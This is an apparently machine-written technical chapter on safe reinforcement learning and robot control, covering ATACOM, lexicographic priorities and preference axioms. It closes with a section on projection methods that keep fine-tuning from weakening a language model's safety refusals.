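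Barrier constraints can conflict when a person is moving. Suppose a mobile robot stands between a wall on its right and a person approaching from the left at 50 centimetres per second. The person is 20 centimetres outside the minimum distance from the robot, and the wall is 10 centimetres outside its own. With γ = 1 per second, the barrier for the person requires the robot to move right at 30 centimetres per second or more, but the barrier for the wall permits at most 10, so no speed satisfies both.

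| Rule | Robot's speed to the right (cm/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both barriers strict | No solution | The controller needs a separate fallback |
| Both relaxed at the same level | 20 | Each barrier broken by 10 |
| Person first, then wall | 30 | Wall barrier broken by 20 |
| Wall first, then person | 10 | Person barrier broken by 20 |
| Stop | 0 | Person barrier broken by 30 |

Stopping is worse for the person than any of the three solutions above it. A broken barrier condition means that a gap is closing faster than the rule permits. The robot has not yet collided with anything, but its safety margin is shrinking, and it will hit something if nothing changes.

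A limit at the top of a hierarchy is a plain constraint if it has no slack variables. With slack variables, it is a strict priority, and the solver always returns the command that breaks the limit least. The robot therefore still has a command to follow in an emergency, though that command may break the limit. Researchers also use slack variables to build safe action spaces for learning agents.

Luo and colleagues use no slack in their initial set, so their controller has no command to send if that set is empty. They suggest preventing this by warning the person holding the robot, for instance through a virtual-reality headset. They also point to two earlier controllers, one for a four-legged robot in a cluttered space and one for an arm near a moving person. Both rank the safety constraints against each other and relax the less important ones first. An engineer decides in advance which constraints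 matter more, for example avoiding a wall or avoiding a person.

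## Can a robot learn by trial and error while staying inside its safety constraints?

A robot that learns by trial and error must try actions before it knows their effects, and some may cause a collision. Ordinary constrained reinforcement learning allows such failures during training and aims for a safe policy at the end. If engineers can specify the safety limits and a model of the robot's motion beforehand, they can prevent nearly all of these failures by excluding unsafe motion from the learning agent's action set from the start.

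### Why training breaks constraints

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent collects a reward for doing its task and a cost for unsafe behaviour. It has to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost per episode, C, within a budget d. Many algorithms train the agent on its reward minus λ times its cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint. After each round of training, the algorithm updates the price:

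λ ← λ + η(C − d)

Suppose the budget is 10, the current policy has a cost of 50, η is 0.01 and λ starts at zero. λ then rises by 0.4 per round. If unsafe behaviour remains the better option for the agent until λ reaches 2, the agent keeps breaking the constraint for five rounds. Once the cost is below the budget, λ falls, and unsafe behaviour can become the better option again.

Lagrangian methods penalize safety violations with a weight that depends on the sum of past violations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that this makes the weight respond late, overshoot and oscillate. Their update rule estimates disturbances and cancels them, which reduced the rate of violations by up to 74% on simulated benchmarks. But it deliberately lets the agent exceed the safety limit early in training and tightens the limit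 gradually, because enforcing it at once makes the oscillations worse.

A policy that meets its budget can still be unsafe at times, because the budget limits only an average. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Günster, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such a budget from a hard constraint, which must hold at every step. **Safe exploration** aims to satisfy hard constraints from the first training episode onwards.

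### Building a safe action space

Liu, Tateo and colleagues (2021) proposed a method for this in *Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*. They named it ATACOM, for "Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold". The later version in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) works like this:

1. The engineer writes each limit as k(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state of the robot and its surroundings.
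2. A slack variable m, which is never negative, turns the limit into an equation, k(s) + m = 0. The slack measures how much room is left. The pairs of s and m that satisfy the equation form a surface, the constraint manifold.
3. The controller treats the slack as an extra joint with its own command, uₘ. The slack changes at the rate α(m)uₘ, where α is zero when no room is left and grows with m.
4. The Jacobian J now has a column for each robot command and one for each slack command. Its null space contains the combined commands that leave k(s) + m unchanged, which are the directions tangent to the surface. The agent's action a selects one of them.
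5. A correction term pulls the state back if it leaves the surface.

Together, the robot command u and the slack command uₘ are

(u, uₘ) = Ba − J⁺ψ − KJ⁺c

The columns of B span the null space. The drift ψ is the rate at which k would change if the robot did nothing, c is the current value of k(s) + m, and K sets the strength of the correction. The formula has the same structure as Jia's general solution for a redundant arm. Here the constraint is the first task, and the agent's action replaces the free joint velocity.

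Each limit adds one equation and one slack variable, so the agent still chooses as many numbers as the robot has commands. An equality constraint, such as keeping a mallet on a table, adds an equation but no slack variable, so the agent chooses one fewer number.

### A robot near a wall

Consider a point robot that moves along a line towards a wall at s = 0. The safe side is negative, so k(s) = s, and the slack is the distance to the wall. If the robot takes velocity commands, then J = (1, α), and a null-space vector of length 1 is

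(α, −1)/√(1 + α²)

When the agent requests a velocity a, the robot therefore moves at a fraction α/√(1 + α²) of that velocity. The next table gives this fraction for two choices of α, with m in metres.

| Distance to wall | Share of requested speed, α = 10m | Share of requested speed, α = e^(10m) − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 99.5% | 100% |
| 30 cm | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10 cm | 71% | 86% |
| 1 cm | 10% | 10% |
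| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Far from the wall, the slack absorbs almost all of the motion, so the robot moves almost exactly as the agent requested. Close to the wall, the slack can barely change, so the robot can barely move any closer. If the robot could also move parallel to the wall, that part of its motion would match the agent's request at any distance.

The mapping makes every action safe, even a random one, so the agent can learn with any standard algorithm. A filter based on a control barrier function usually has to solve an optimisation problem at each step instead. In a simulated drone task, Liu and colleagues found ATACOM safer than such a filter and less sensitive to disturbances.

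The drift term makes the robot retreat from approaching obstacles. If the wall approaches at 0.5 metres per second and α = 10m, the term makes the robot retreat at 0.005 metres per second when the wall is a metre away, 0.25 when it is 10 centimetres away, and 0.5 when they touch. The controller ignores drift that increases the distance, because otherwise the robot would follow an obstacle that was moving away.

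Suppose something has pushed the robot 2 centimetres past the limit. The slack can't be negative, so it stays at zero and c is 0.02 metres. With K at 5 per second, the correction moves the robot back at 10 centimetres per second. When the robot is on the safe side of the limit, the controller sets the slack so that c is zero, and the correction is zero too.

### What the guarantee requires

ATACOM requires knowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't need. The engineer needs a model of the robot in which the commands act linearly, ṡ = f(s) + G(s)u, and a differentiable formula for every constraint. When several constraints bind at once, the robot must be able to control each independently, so there can't be more binding constraints than commands. The motors must also be able to carry out the resulting command. If the robot takes acceleration commands, the constraints must include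 speed as well as position, so that the robot starts braking in time.

Liu and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a robot starting within its limits stays within them, and one starting slightly outside returns. The exceptions are points where the correction has no direction, such as the exact centre of a round obstacle.

With disturbances or errors in the model, the proof only limits how far the robot can violate a constraint. For the point robot, this bound is the largest disturbance divided by K. If an unmodelled push of up to 5 centimetres per second moves the robot and K is 5 per second, the robot can end up as much as 1 centimetre past the limit. A larger K shrinks the bound, but at 50 commands a second, a K above 100 makes each correction more than twice as large as the error, so the error grows.

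The proof also assumes continuous time. An engineer might choose α = 100m to let the robot move freely until it is very close to the wall. At 1 millimetre from the wall, this α reduces a request of 1 metre per second to about 0.1 metres per second. If the controller holds that speed for a fiftieth of a second before updating, the robot moves about 2 millimetres and crosses the limit. A steeper α therefore needs more frequent control updates.

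### Learning air hockey

The first experiments took place in simulation with a perfect model of the robot. In one of them, a three-joint arm learned to hit a puck into a goal while keeping its mallet on the table and its joints within their position and speed limits. Liu and colleagues compared ATACOM with unconstrained learning and with SafeLayer, which learns the constraints from data and corrects the agent's actions. ATACOM learned best and had the smallest violations. SafeLayer failed to learn the joint-speed limits properly, and its learned constraints were too restrictive for good play. Only ATACOM had the true constraints, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well each method corrects actions.

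A seven-joint KUKA arm then trained on the same game with different time steps. It learned to hit the puck when the steps were 1, 2 or 4 milliseconds long. At 20 milliseconds, the correction term dominated the commands and the arm learned poorly.

In the 2024 experiments, a simulated KUKA arm trained for 3 million steps under 21 constraints on its joints, its mallet, and the height of its elbow and wrist. When the robot model used an accurate top speed, the arm broke a constraint in 0.1% of training episodes, mainly because it received only 50 commands a second and followed them imperfectly. Overstating the top speed generally increased violations, because the motors could not carry out the commands needed to keep the arm safe. Understating it generally led to fewer violations but slower shots.

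The trained policy scored in 87% of attempts in simulation but only 12% on the physical robot, where the arm and the puck moved slightly differently. Liu and colleagues then let the physical robot keep learning for 3,000 episodes, which took about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back. They tested it on 100 shots after every 500 episodes.

| Controller on the physical robot | Shots scored | Average puck speed |
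|---|---|---|
| Policy from simulation | 12% | 0.97 m/s |
| Planner that optimises each shot | 30% | 1.23 m/s |
| Policy after 3,000 real episodes | 71% | 0.97 m/s |

The largest violation in these tests was close to zero. The robot began with a policy from simulation, and the researchers estimated that training from scratch on the physical arm would have taken more than 100 hours. After the first 500 episodes, the robot played worse than before, because its estimates of future reward still reflected the simulator. A safety constraint doesn't prevent this setback, but it can keep a robot that plays badly from hitting the table. The planner scored lower partly because it had a different aim. It was built for speed and did not adapt to the table's uneven air flow.

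### Moving obstacles and people

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended ATACOM to wheeled robots, which can't move sideways, and to constraints that depend on things the robot doesn't control. They used a neural network trained to estimate the distance from any point to the surface of a person or piece of furniture. Because the network is differentiable, it can supply the Jacobian.

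In a simulated room, a mobile TIAGo++ robot learned to reach its goals while another robot drove around, ignoring it. ATACOM had far fewer collisions than SafeLayer, which this time received the same constraint functions. SafeLayer corrects an action only when the action would break a constraint, so it needs a wider margin around moving objects. A simple hand-written rule that steered straight for the goal, when run through ATACOM, did even better than the learned policy. Among tables and shelves, however, the same rule got stuck and the learned policy did better.

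The hardest task was to carry a cup of water past a person at a shared table. The simulated person followed recorded human movements. Over 2 million training steps, the robot had 9.2 collisions on average, with a standard deviation of 8.1. That rate is very low for a robot that is still exploring, but it would be far too high with a real person.

Liu and colleagues trained the policy in simulation before running it on a physical robot. In 25 trials with a person looking at a phone, the robot had no collisions and succeeded 96% of the time, using granulated sugar in place of water. A motion-capture system tracked the person's position. These trials tested a policy that was already trained, so they don't establish that a robot can safely learn next to a person.

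Errors in perception matter because the drift term depends on how fast an obstacle is moving. In the 2024 paper, a simulated robot used a fixed rule to reach a target among ten obstacles moving in circles. The obstacles' top speed was 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times the robot's. The table gives the share of 1,000 runs in which the robot arrived in time without a collision.

| Information about obstacle speed | Slow obstacles | Equal speed | Fast obstacles |
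|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 90% | 87% |
| Estimated from noisy positions | 93% | 64% | 58% |
| None | 55% | 34% | 24% |

Even with exact information, the robot could not always stay safe. Some obstacles moved too fast to escape, and sometimes several came close at once and left no safe action. When no safe action exists, ATACOM still returns a command, a least-squares compromise among the constraints, but the proof no longer applies.

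ATACOM can also work with a policy trained without it. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) adds it as a safety layer after π0, a general-purpose model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. Without the layer, the physical arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. With it, every run stayed within the constraints, the average success rate was similar, and successful runs took an average of 25 seconds instead of 23. The researchers themselves drew the boxes around the obstacles for these tests.

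### Learning the constraint itself

A robot can satisfy a constraint now and still be heading for a collision it can't avoid. ATACOM checks only the present step, so the engineer has to write a constraint that allows for braking distances and motor limits. When Günster and colleagues gave ATACOM a constraint that didn't allow for these in a simulated air-hockey task, the robot broke its limits about as much as one trained without any safety method.

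An extension called D-ATACOM learns the constraint from experience. For each state, it estimates the total future violation under the current policy and how uncertain that estimate is, then keeps the robot in states where the total is likely to be small. In the simulated room with two robots, D-ATACOM was safer and performed better than every method it was compared with, including ones that adjust a penalty on violations. In air hockey it was safer than those methods but learned more slowly, and it ended up hitting more cautiously near the table's edge.

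The drawback of this flexibility is that the robot has to enter unsafe states to learn which states lead to violations. Günster and colleagues call this an obstacle to training on physical robots. They suggest learning first from previously collected data, which should reduce violations early in training.

### Constraints that work in one direction

The table for the wall applies whether the robot is approaching or backing away. A robot 1 centimetre from the wall that tries to back away at 1 metre per second moves at only 0.1 metres per second. In July 2026, Magliano, Liu and colleagues addressed this weakness in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that the original method keeps the agent near a boundary once it gets there, which slows learning, especially early on.

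The new controller first compensates for drift. It then calculates whether the requested action would move the robot towards each limit, and builds the null space without the limits the robot would move away from. With α = 10m, the robot takes 0.09 seconds to retreat from 1 centimetre to 10 centimetres from the wall, compared with 0.25 seconds under the original method. It still approaches the wall as slowly as before.

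Magliano and colleagues compared the two versions in simulation, with 15 runs for each setting. The tasks were air hockey, with the KUKA arm and with a three-joint arm, and a drone following a moving target around a pillar. Directional constraints made learning faster in every task and generally improved the final performance. Violations were mostly lower or about the same, except in the first rounds of training, when directional constraints led to more. All the violations were close to zero. The KUKA arm's faster shots may still have caused small ones, because the model left out the motors' torques and the low-level controller. Directional constraints also performed well with a wider safety margin, which had held back the original version.

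Magliano and colleagues state that the original guarantee carries over if the model and constraints are perfect. Their argument assumes that the adjusted action points away from every limit the controller ignored, which can fail in a sharp corner. Suppose the robot touches one of two walls that meet at 30 degrees, and the agent requests a motion into that wall and slightly away from the other. The controller ignores the second wall and removes the motion into the first, so the robot slides along the first wall. If it slides towards the corner, it approaches the ignored wall, and only the correction term pushes it back after it has crossed the limit. Checking the adjusted action against all the limits again would catch this case. The method has not yet run on a physical robot, but the researchers hope to use it on one to learn air hockey from scratch.

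## How does reinforcement learning pursue goals in strict order?

Null-space projection depends only on the current state, so the robot that Rietz and colleagues describe gets stuck inside a U-shaped obstacle. At the closed end of the U, the projector removes forward motion, which is the only motion the goal task produces. The robot therefore stops permanently, although it could back out and drive round the obstacle.

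The projection at the closed end of the U is correct. The mistake was entering the U several metres earlier, when doing so was safe and looked like progress. According to Rietz and colleagues, a classical controller can only do better if someone programs a goal task that accounts for the obstacle. A learning agent can instead estimate the long-term results of its actions and learn to stay outside.

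### Indifference spaces

Reinforcement learning often represents long-term results with a **Q-function**, Q(s, a), which is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward loses 1% of its weight for each step of delay.

The **indifference space** of the higher task is the set of actions that are as good for that task as the best one. Exact equality would often leave a single action, so Rietz and colleagues allow a small loss ε:

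max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ ε

The maximum is over all actions a′. This set serves the same purpose as a null space, but it can have any shape, and its actions preserve nearly all of the expected total reward rather than just a quantity at the present moment. The set contains every action when the agent is far from an obstacle, but it may contain very few when the agent is beside one.

The 2022 paper proposed a way to find this set from the derivatives of Q₁, without experiments. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, test the inequality directly. Their method, PSQD, has four steps:

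1. Learn the higher task without restrictions, which gives Q₁.
2. In every state, exclude the actions that fail the inequality.
3. Choose among the remaining actions with probability proportional to e^Q₂, where Q₂ is the Q-function of the lower task.
4. Train Q₂ further with the exclusions in force.

The first three steps are equivalent to using a single Q-function, ln c₁ + Q₂, where c₁ is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for an excluded one. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an excluded action has probability zero no matter how large Q₂ is.

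The fourth step cures the short-sightedness. Suppose the goal task gives a reward of −1 per step until the robot arrives or 100 steps have passed, and ignore discounting. At the mouth of the U, both options are safe:

| | Enter the U | Drive round it |
|---|---|---|
| Q₂ learned without the obstacle | −10 | −16 |
| Q₂ after further training | −100 | −16 |

At first, the robot enters about 400 times as often as it drives round, since e⁶ is about 403. After further training, it practically never enters. (The table leaves out a bonus for varied behaviour, which PSQD adds to help it find many near-optimal actions instead of one.)

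In a simulated two-dimensional world, an agent that had completed only the first three steps never hit the obstacle, but it sometimes got trapped when it started in the middle. The fourth step fixed this using only data saved from the separate training on the goal task. The agent then did about as well as the reference path planner.

Rietz and colleagues also compared PSQD with five other methods, including a version that replaced the exclusions with a penalty. Only PSQD had no collisions while learning to reach the goal. Some of the others earned more reward on the goal task because they drove through the obstacle. In a test on a simulated arm with nine-dimensional actions, PSQD steered the arm around a forbidden block, while a method that added the two Q-functions moved the arm through it.

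The count of zero collisions excludes step 1, when the agent learns Q₁ by colliding often enough to discover that collisions are bad. In ATACOM, an engineer supplies the constraints as a formula instead. An error in Q₁ can also allow a dangerous action. Someone has to choose ε by hand, on the scale of Q₁, and Rietz and colleagues suggest inspecting Q₁ in key states to find a value that excludes the unwanted actions.

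### Planning through the projector

A robot with a good model of its own motion can look ahead without learning a Q-function. In *Task Hierarchical Control via Null-Space Projection and Path Integral Approach*, Patil, Funada and colleagues (2025) simulated a wheeled robot for which avoiding a round obstacle took priority over reaching a goal behind it. With simple feedback controllers for both tasks, the robot drove up to the obstacle, backed away and kept oscillating, and it never reached the goal.

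They kept the projector and replaced only the controller for the goal task. The new one uses **path-integral control**, which works as follows at each step:

1. Simulate 10,000 random variations of the robot's motion.
2. Add up a cost S for each one, based on its distance from the goal along the way.
3. Average the random inputs, giving each a weight of e^(−S/λ), where λ is a constant.

With λ = 1, a motion whose cost is 2 lower than another's gets about seven times the weight. The simulated motions already include the effects of the avoidance controller and the projector, so their costs reflect what the robot would do near the obstacle. In all 100 simulated runs, the robot went around the obstacle and reached the goal.

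In a second simulation, two robots had to avoid the obstacle, bring their midpoint to a goal and keep a set distance from each other, in that order of priority. They too succeeded in all 100 runs. The method projects the third task successively, through N₁N₂, so this task can disturb the midpoint while the avoidance task is active, but it can't disturb avoidance.

This method needs no training, but it has to run thousands of simulations at every step, and it can only detect problems that occur within the simulated time. The robot would still get trapped in a dead end that becomes apparent only after that.

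### Projecting policy gradients

PSQD has to test candidate actions one by one, which becomes harder as actions gain dimensions. A policy-gradient method avoids this by adjusting the policy's parameters. For each objective i, it estimates a gradient gᵢ, the direction in which a small parameter change raises that objective's expected total reward fastest.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, look for an update d that satisfies gᵢ·d ≥ 0 for every higher objective, so that to first order none of them gets worse. Of all such updates, they choose the one closest to the gradient of the lower objective. With two objectives, if g₁·g₂ is negative, the answer is

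d = g₂ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₁‖²) g₁

and otherwise d = g₂. Take a policy with two parameters, a safety gradient g₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and a speed gradient g₂ = (1, −2).

- g₁·g₂ = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so following g₂ would reduce safety.
- g₁ has length 1, so d = (1, −2) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2).
- g₁·d = 0.96 − 0.96 = 0, so safety stays the same to first order.
- g₂·d = 1.6 + 2.4 = 4, compared with 5 without the projection.

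With a step size of 0.01, the plain update would lower safety by about 0.01 and raise speed by 0.05. The projected update would raise speed by 0.04 and leave safety unchanged.

If g₂ were (2, 1) instead, g₁·g₂ would be 2, so LPPG-RL would use g₂ unchanged and both objectives would improve. A null-space projector would reduce g₂ to (0.8, −0.6), removing all of the gain in safety and four fifths of the gain in speed.

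With several higher-priority objectives, one round of projections may not be enough, because removing a conflict with one objective can create a conflict with another. For the same reason, successive projection in robots can let lower-priority tasks interfere with higher-priority ones. LPPG-RL uses Dykstra's algorithm, which cycles through the objectives, keeping track of its earlier corrections, until it reaches the closest permitted update. With three objectives, this took about 0.9 milliseconds, compared with 18 milliseconds for the fastest general-purpose solver tested. With 50 to 100 objectives, the speed advantage disappeared.

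Projection also can't make an unsafe policy safe, because when safety and speed conflict, the projected update leaves safety unchanged. LPPG-RL therefore draws a random number N before each update, aims the update at objective N, and protects only the objectives ranked above it. With three objectives, each is the target in about a third of the updates. If the only permitted update is zero, the algorithm targets objective N − 1 instead.

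Qiu and colleagues tested LPPG-RL on a simulated map. The agent had to stay inside the boundary, avoid a rectangular obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority. After a million training steps, it could do all three. Earlier algorithms by Tercan and Prabhu and by Skalse and colleagues earned more reward for reaching the goal but failed to avoid the obstacle. With two goals, swapping their ranks changed which side of the obstacle the agent preferred. Without the random choice of N, the agent earned more from the lower-ranked goal than from the higher-ranked one, so the projection alone did not produce the intended order. All of these tests used variants of the same map.

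The convergence theorem doesn't cover the case where projection matters most. It limits the step size to 2gᵢ·d / (Lᵢ‖d‖²), where Lᵢ measures the curvature of objective i. In the example, g₁·d is zero, so the limit is also zero, and any nonzero step can lower safety slightly. If L₁ is 1, a step of 0.01 can lower safety by up to 0.0002, which is a fiftieth of the loss without projection.

Tercan and Prabhu's algorithm can leave a margin for this by requiring the update to stay within, say, 80 degrees of the protected gradient instead of 90, so that the protected objective should rise slightly. Qiu and colleagues found the algorithm's thresholds hard to set without prior knowledge of the rewards, and in the tests with two goals it got stuck on the third of the four objectives.

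Both algorithms protect an average over many episodes and estimate its gradient from episodes that may include collisions. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has since applied one-sided projection to language models, using it to adjust training corrections that oppose a higher-priority objective.

### Learning from recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning avoids collisions during training by using only recorded data. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a strict order by training the policy in two phases. The first lowers the policy's expected safety cost, and the second raises its reward while keeping that cost within a budget κ. In both phases, the policy must stay close to the recorded behaviour because the data contain little evidence about other actions.

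The second phase retrains the same network, so it could undo what the first phase learned. To prevent this, the second phase penalizes the safety cost with a learned weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier used in ordinary constrained reinforcement learning.

Yang and colleagues compared LexiSafe with five other methods on 12 simulated tasks. Three of the five exceeded the budget on some tasks. The other two, FISOR and LSPC-O, stayed within it on every task, as did LexiSafe. Averages over the 12 tasks are:

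| Method | Reward | Cost as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| LSPC-O | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| LexiSafe | 0.69 | 0.56 |

LexiSafe earned the most reward of the three, but it would rank last if lower cost always took priority. Yang and colleagues treat all policies with costs below the budget as equally safe, so LexiSafe follows a threshold rule.

A second version of LexiSafe ranks several costs. In a driving simulator, it met its limits on crashes and speeding regardless of which was ranked first, and only then increased the reward. A comparison method subtracted weighted costs from the reward, with crashes weighted 10 to 5,000 times as heavily as speeding. None of these weights gave a satisfactory policy, and weighting crashes more heavily did not reliably reduce them.

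Yang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how far the cost can exceed κ. The bound shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so four times as much data halves it. The proof assumes that the recordings cover the situations the new policy will encounter, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge is hard to check in practice.

### When strict preferences are coherent

In the 1940s, von Neumann and Morgenstern set out four axioms for rational choice between gambles.

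- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

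An agent whose preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms acts as if it maximised the expected value of a single number. Strict priority for safety violates one of these axioms, continuity. Suppose an agent prefers a fast delivery to a slow one, and a slow delivery to a serious accident. Continuity requires some gamble between the fast delivery and the accident to be exactly as good as the slow delivery. Under strict priority, no such gamble exists, because any chance of an accident makes the gamble worse than the slow delivery, and with no chance of one, the agent gets the fast delivery, which is better.

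Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three axioms can be represented by a list of numbers, which the agent compares lexicographically. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this to sequences of decisions by adding an axiom that past events don't change the ranking of future ones. It also defines a Safety First axiom, under which some outcome is so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe alternative. The agent then needs exactly two numbers. It first compares options by the probability of staying safe, then breaks ties by the expected reward if it stays safe.

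Constraints and penalties lead to different choices. Suppose a slow route has a reward of 2 and no risk of an accident, while a fast route has a reward of 10 and an 8% risk.

| Rule | Best choice | Risk | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of at most 5% | Fast route at random, 62.5% of the time | 5% | 7 |
| Penalty of 0.5 per percentage point | Fast route | 8% | 10 |
| Penalty of 2 per percentage point | Slow route | 0% | 2 |
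| Safety first, then reward | Slow route | 0% | 2 |

The constraint violates independence as well as continuity. If the robot can't randomise, it has to take the slow route. If a coin toss cancels half of all trips before they start, the fast route's overall risk falls to 4%, which is within the limit, so the robot switches to it even though neither route has changed. The lexicographic rule picks the slow route in both cases.

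According to Shakerinava and colleagues, these violations explain why the best policy for a constrained problem may have to act at random and may depend on where the robot starts. They prove that a lexicographic problem with finitely many states has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state if every objective discounts the future. Their safety-first utility does not meet this condition as stated, because it counts a late accident as heavily as an early one.

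### Making room for lower goals

Coherent preferences can still be impractical. Taken literally, Safety First would keep a delivery robot in its depot if leaving added one chance in a billion of an accident. When outcomes involve chance, two actions are rarely exactly equally safe, so the lower goals would hardly ever influence a decision. Errors in learned estimates add to the problem. If two equally safe actions have estimated safety values of 10.001 and 9.999, a strict agent picks the first, even if it is much slower. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that nobody would trade off, and that such cases may be uncommon.

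One approach applies the slack rule to action values, with a tolerance τ. Skalse and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the exact lexicographic optimum if τ is smaller than the smallest gap between any two actions' values, which is generally unknown in advance. With a larger τ, the first objective can fall as much as τ/(1 − γ) below its optimum, because the agent can use the tolerance again at every step. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.1, this limit is 10, and lowering it to 1 requires reducing τ to 0.01.

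Wray and colleagues met the same difficulty in 2015 with a planning method. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that this method also lets the order of priorities depend on the state. According to Tercan and Prabhu, slacks small enough for the method's guarantee are generally too tight to be useful. Later researchers ignored this limit on slack and gave up the guarantee, but reported that the method could still work well in practice.

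Slack also makes choices less coherent than they are under strict priority, because removing an option the robot wasn't using can change its choice. Suppose three routes have safety scores of 10, 9.2 and 8.4 and speeds of 1, 5 and 9, and the slack is 1. The robot takes the second route, the fastest within 1 point of the safest. If the first route closes, the highest remaining safety score is 9.2, so the robot switches to the third route, which is faster but less safe.

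A threshold avoids this because it doesn't depend on which other options are available. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári built thresholds into Q-learning in 1998. The agent compares min(τᵢ, Qᵢ) instead of Qᵢ, where τᵢ is the threshold for objective i (notation from *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018).

Thresholds are difficult because they can make the best action depend on what has already happened. Suppose a robot must deliver a parcel within 30 minutes and, as a second goal, save energy. From a certain junction, an easy route takes 15 minutes and a steep one takes 5. If the robot reaches the junction after 10 minutes, it should take the easy route. If it arrives after 24 minutes, only the steep one is fast enough. A Q-function whose only information about the robot's state is its location ranks the routes the same way in both cases.

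Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which computes the value of an action from its immediate reward and the value of the next state. The equation assumes that the state contains everything relevant to the decision. Thresholds can violate this assumption, in which case the usual proof of convergence no longer holds. Tercan and Prabhu found that thresholded Q-learning performs very poorly in most cases, including the common one where the first goal is to reach a place and the others depend on the route taken. They turned to policy gradient methods partly because these don't need an optimal Q-function.

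Another solution is to add the missing history to the state. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) does this for a planner whose first objective is to keep the worst single cost of a journey low. The planner stores the worst cost so far in the state, and at each priority level it keeps every action within ε of the best. The delivery robot could store the minutes elapsed in the same way, but this would multiply the number of states. With 1,000 locations and 30 possible times, there would be 30,000 states.

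## How do projection defences protect a language model's safety during fine-tuning?

Projection defences limit the directions in which fine-tuning can change a language model, because even harmless training data can weaken its refusals. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 2023 model Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary maths problems, and the share of its replies to malicious prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe rose from 2.4% to 8.8%. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites other studies in which harmless data weakened a model's safety. This doesn't always happen, and in one test in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a small Llama model's refusal rate rose from 82% to 95% after harmless fine-tuning.

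### Ancestors in continual learning

Continual learning is the study of networks that learn several tasks in sequence. Training on a new task tends to erase what the network learned from earlier ones. Between 2019 and 2021, three methods used projection to prevent this.

Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues introduced orthogonal gradient descent in 2019. It stores gradients of the network's outputs on examples from earlier tasks and removes the components along them from every new gradient. Each stored gradient has one number per weight, so it takes up 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes per number.

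Gradient projection memory, published by Saha, Garg and Roy in 2021, needs far less storage. It records the inputs that reach each layer, finds their main directions, and keeps later updates perpendicular to them. Each stored direction has as many numbers as the layer's input, which is 4,096 for most layers in Llama-2-7B.

Adam-NSCL (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) also works from layer inputs, but it computes Adam's step first and then projects that step. The order matters because Adam, an optimiser used to train many networks, rescales each component of the gradient separately, which can undo an earlier projection. In the LPPG-RL example, the projected update (1.6, −1.2) was perpendicular to the safety gradient (0.6, 0.8). Adam's first step keeps only the signs, so it would move along (1, −1), whose dot product with the safety gradient is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 instead of zero.

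Safety researchers adopted both the algebra and the framing of continual learning. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) reverses the usual roles, protecting a model's general abilities while training it to be safe.

### The derivation for one layer

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. To protect its behaviour on harmful prompts, run those prompts through the model, record the inputs that reach the layer, and make them the columns of a matrix K. If fine-tuning adds a change D to the weights, the layer's outputs for the recorded inputs become

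(W + D)K = WK + DK

They stay the same exactly when DK = 0, which means that every row of D is perpendicular to every recorded input.

To enforce this, the defence computes C = KKᵀ and finds its eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. Each such eigenvector v is perpendicular to every recorded input (the columns of K), because the squared length of Kᵀv is vᵀCv = 0. These eigenvectors form the columns of a matrix Q, and the projector is P = QQᵀ. The layer uses DP in place of D. Since PK = 0, DPK = 0 for any D.

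Suppose a layer takes two numbers and returns one, and the only recorded input is K = (1, 1). The unused direction is (1, −1), so the projection matrix P has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). If a training step would change the weights by D = (2, 0), the output for K would rise by 2. The projected change, DP = (1, −1), leaves the output for K unchanged, since 1 − 1 = 0.

| Input to the layer | Change in output from (2, 0) | Change in output from (1, −1) |
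|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), recorded | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0.8), similar but not recorded | 2 | 0.2 |
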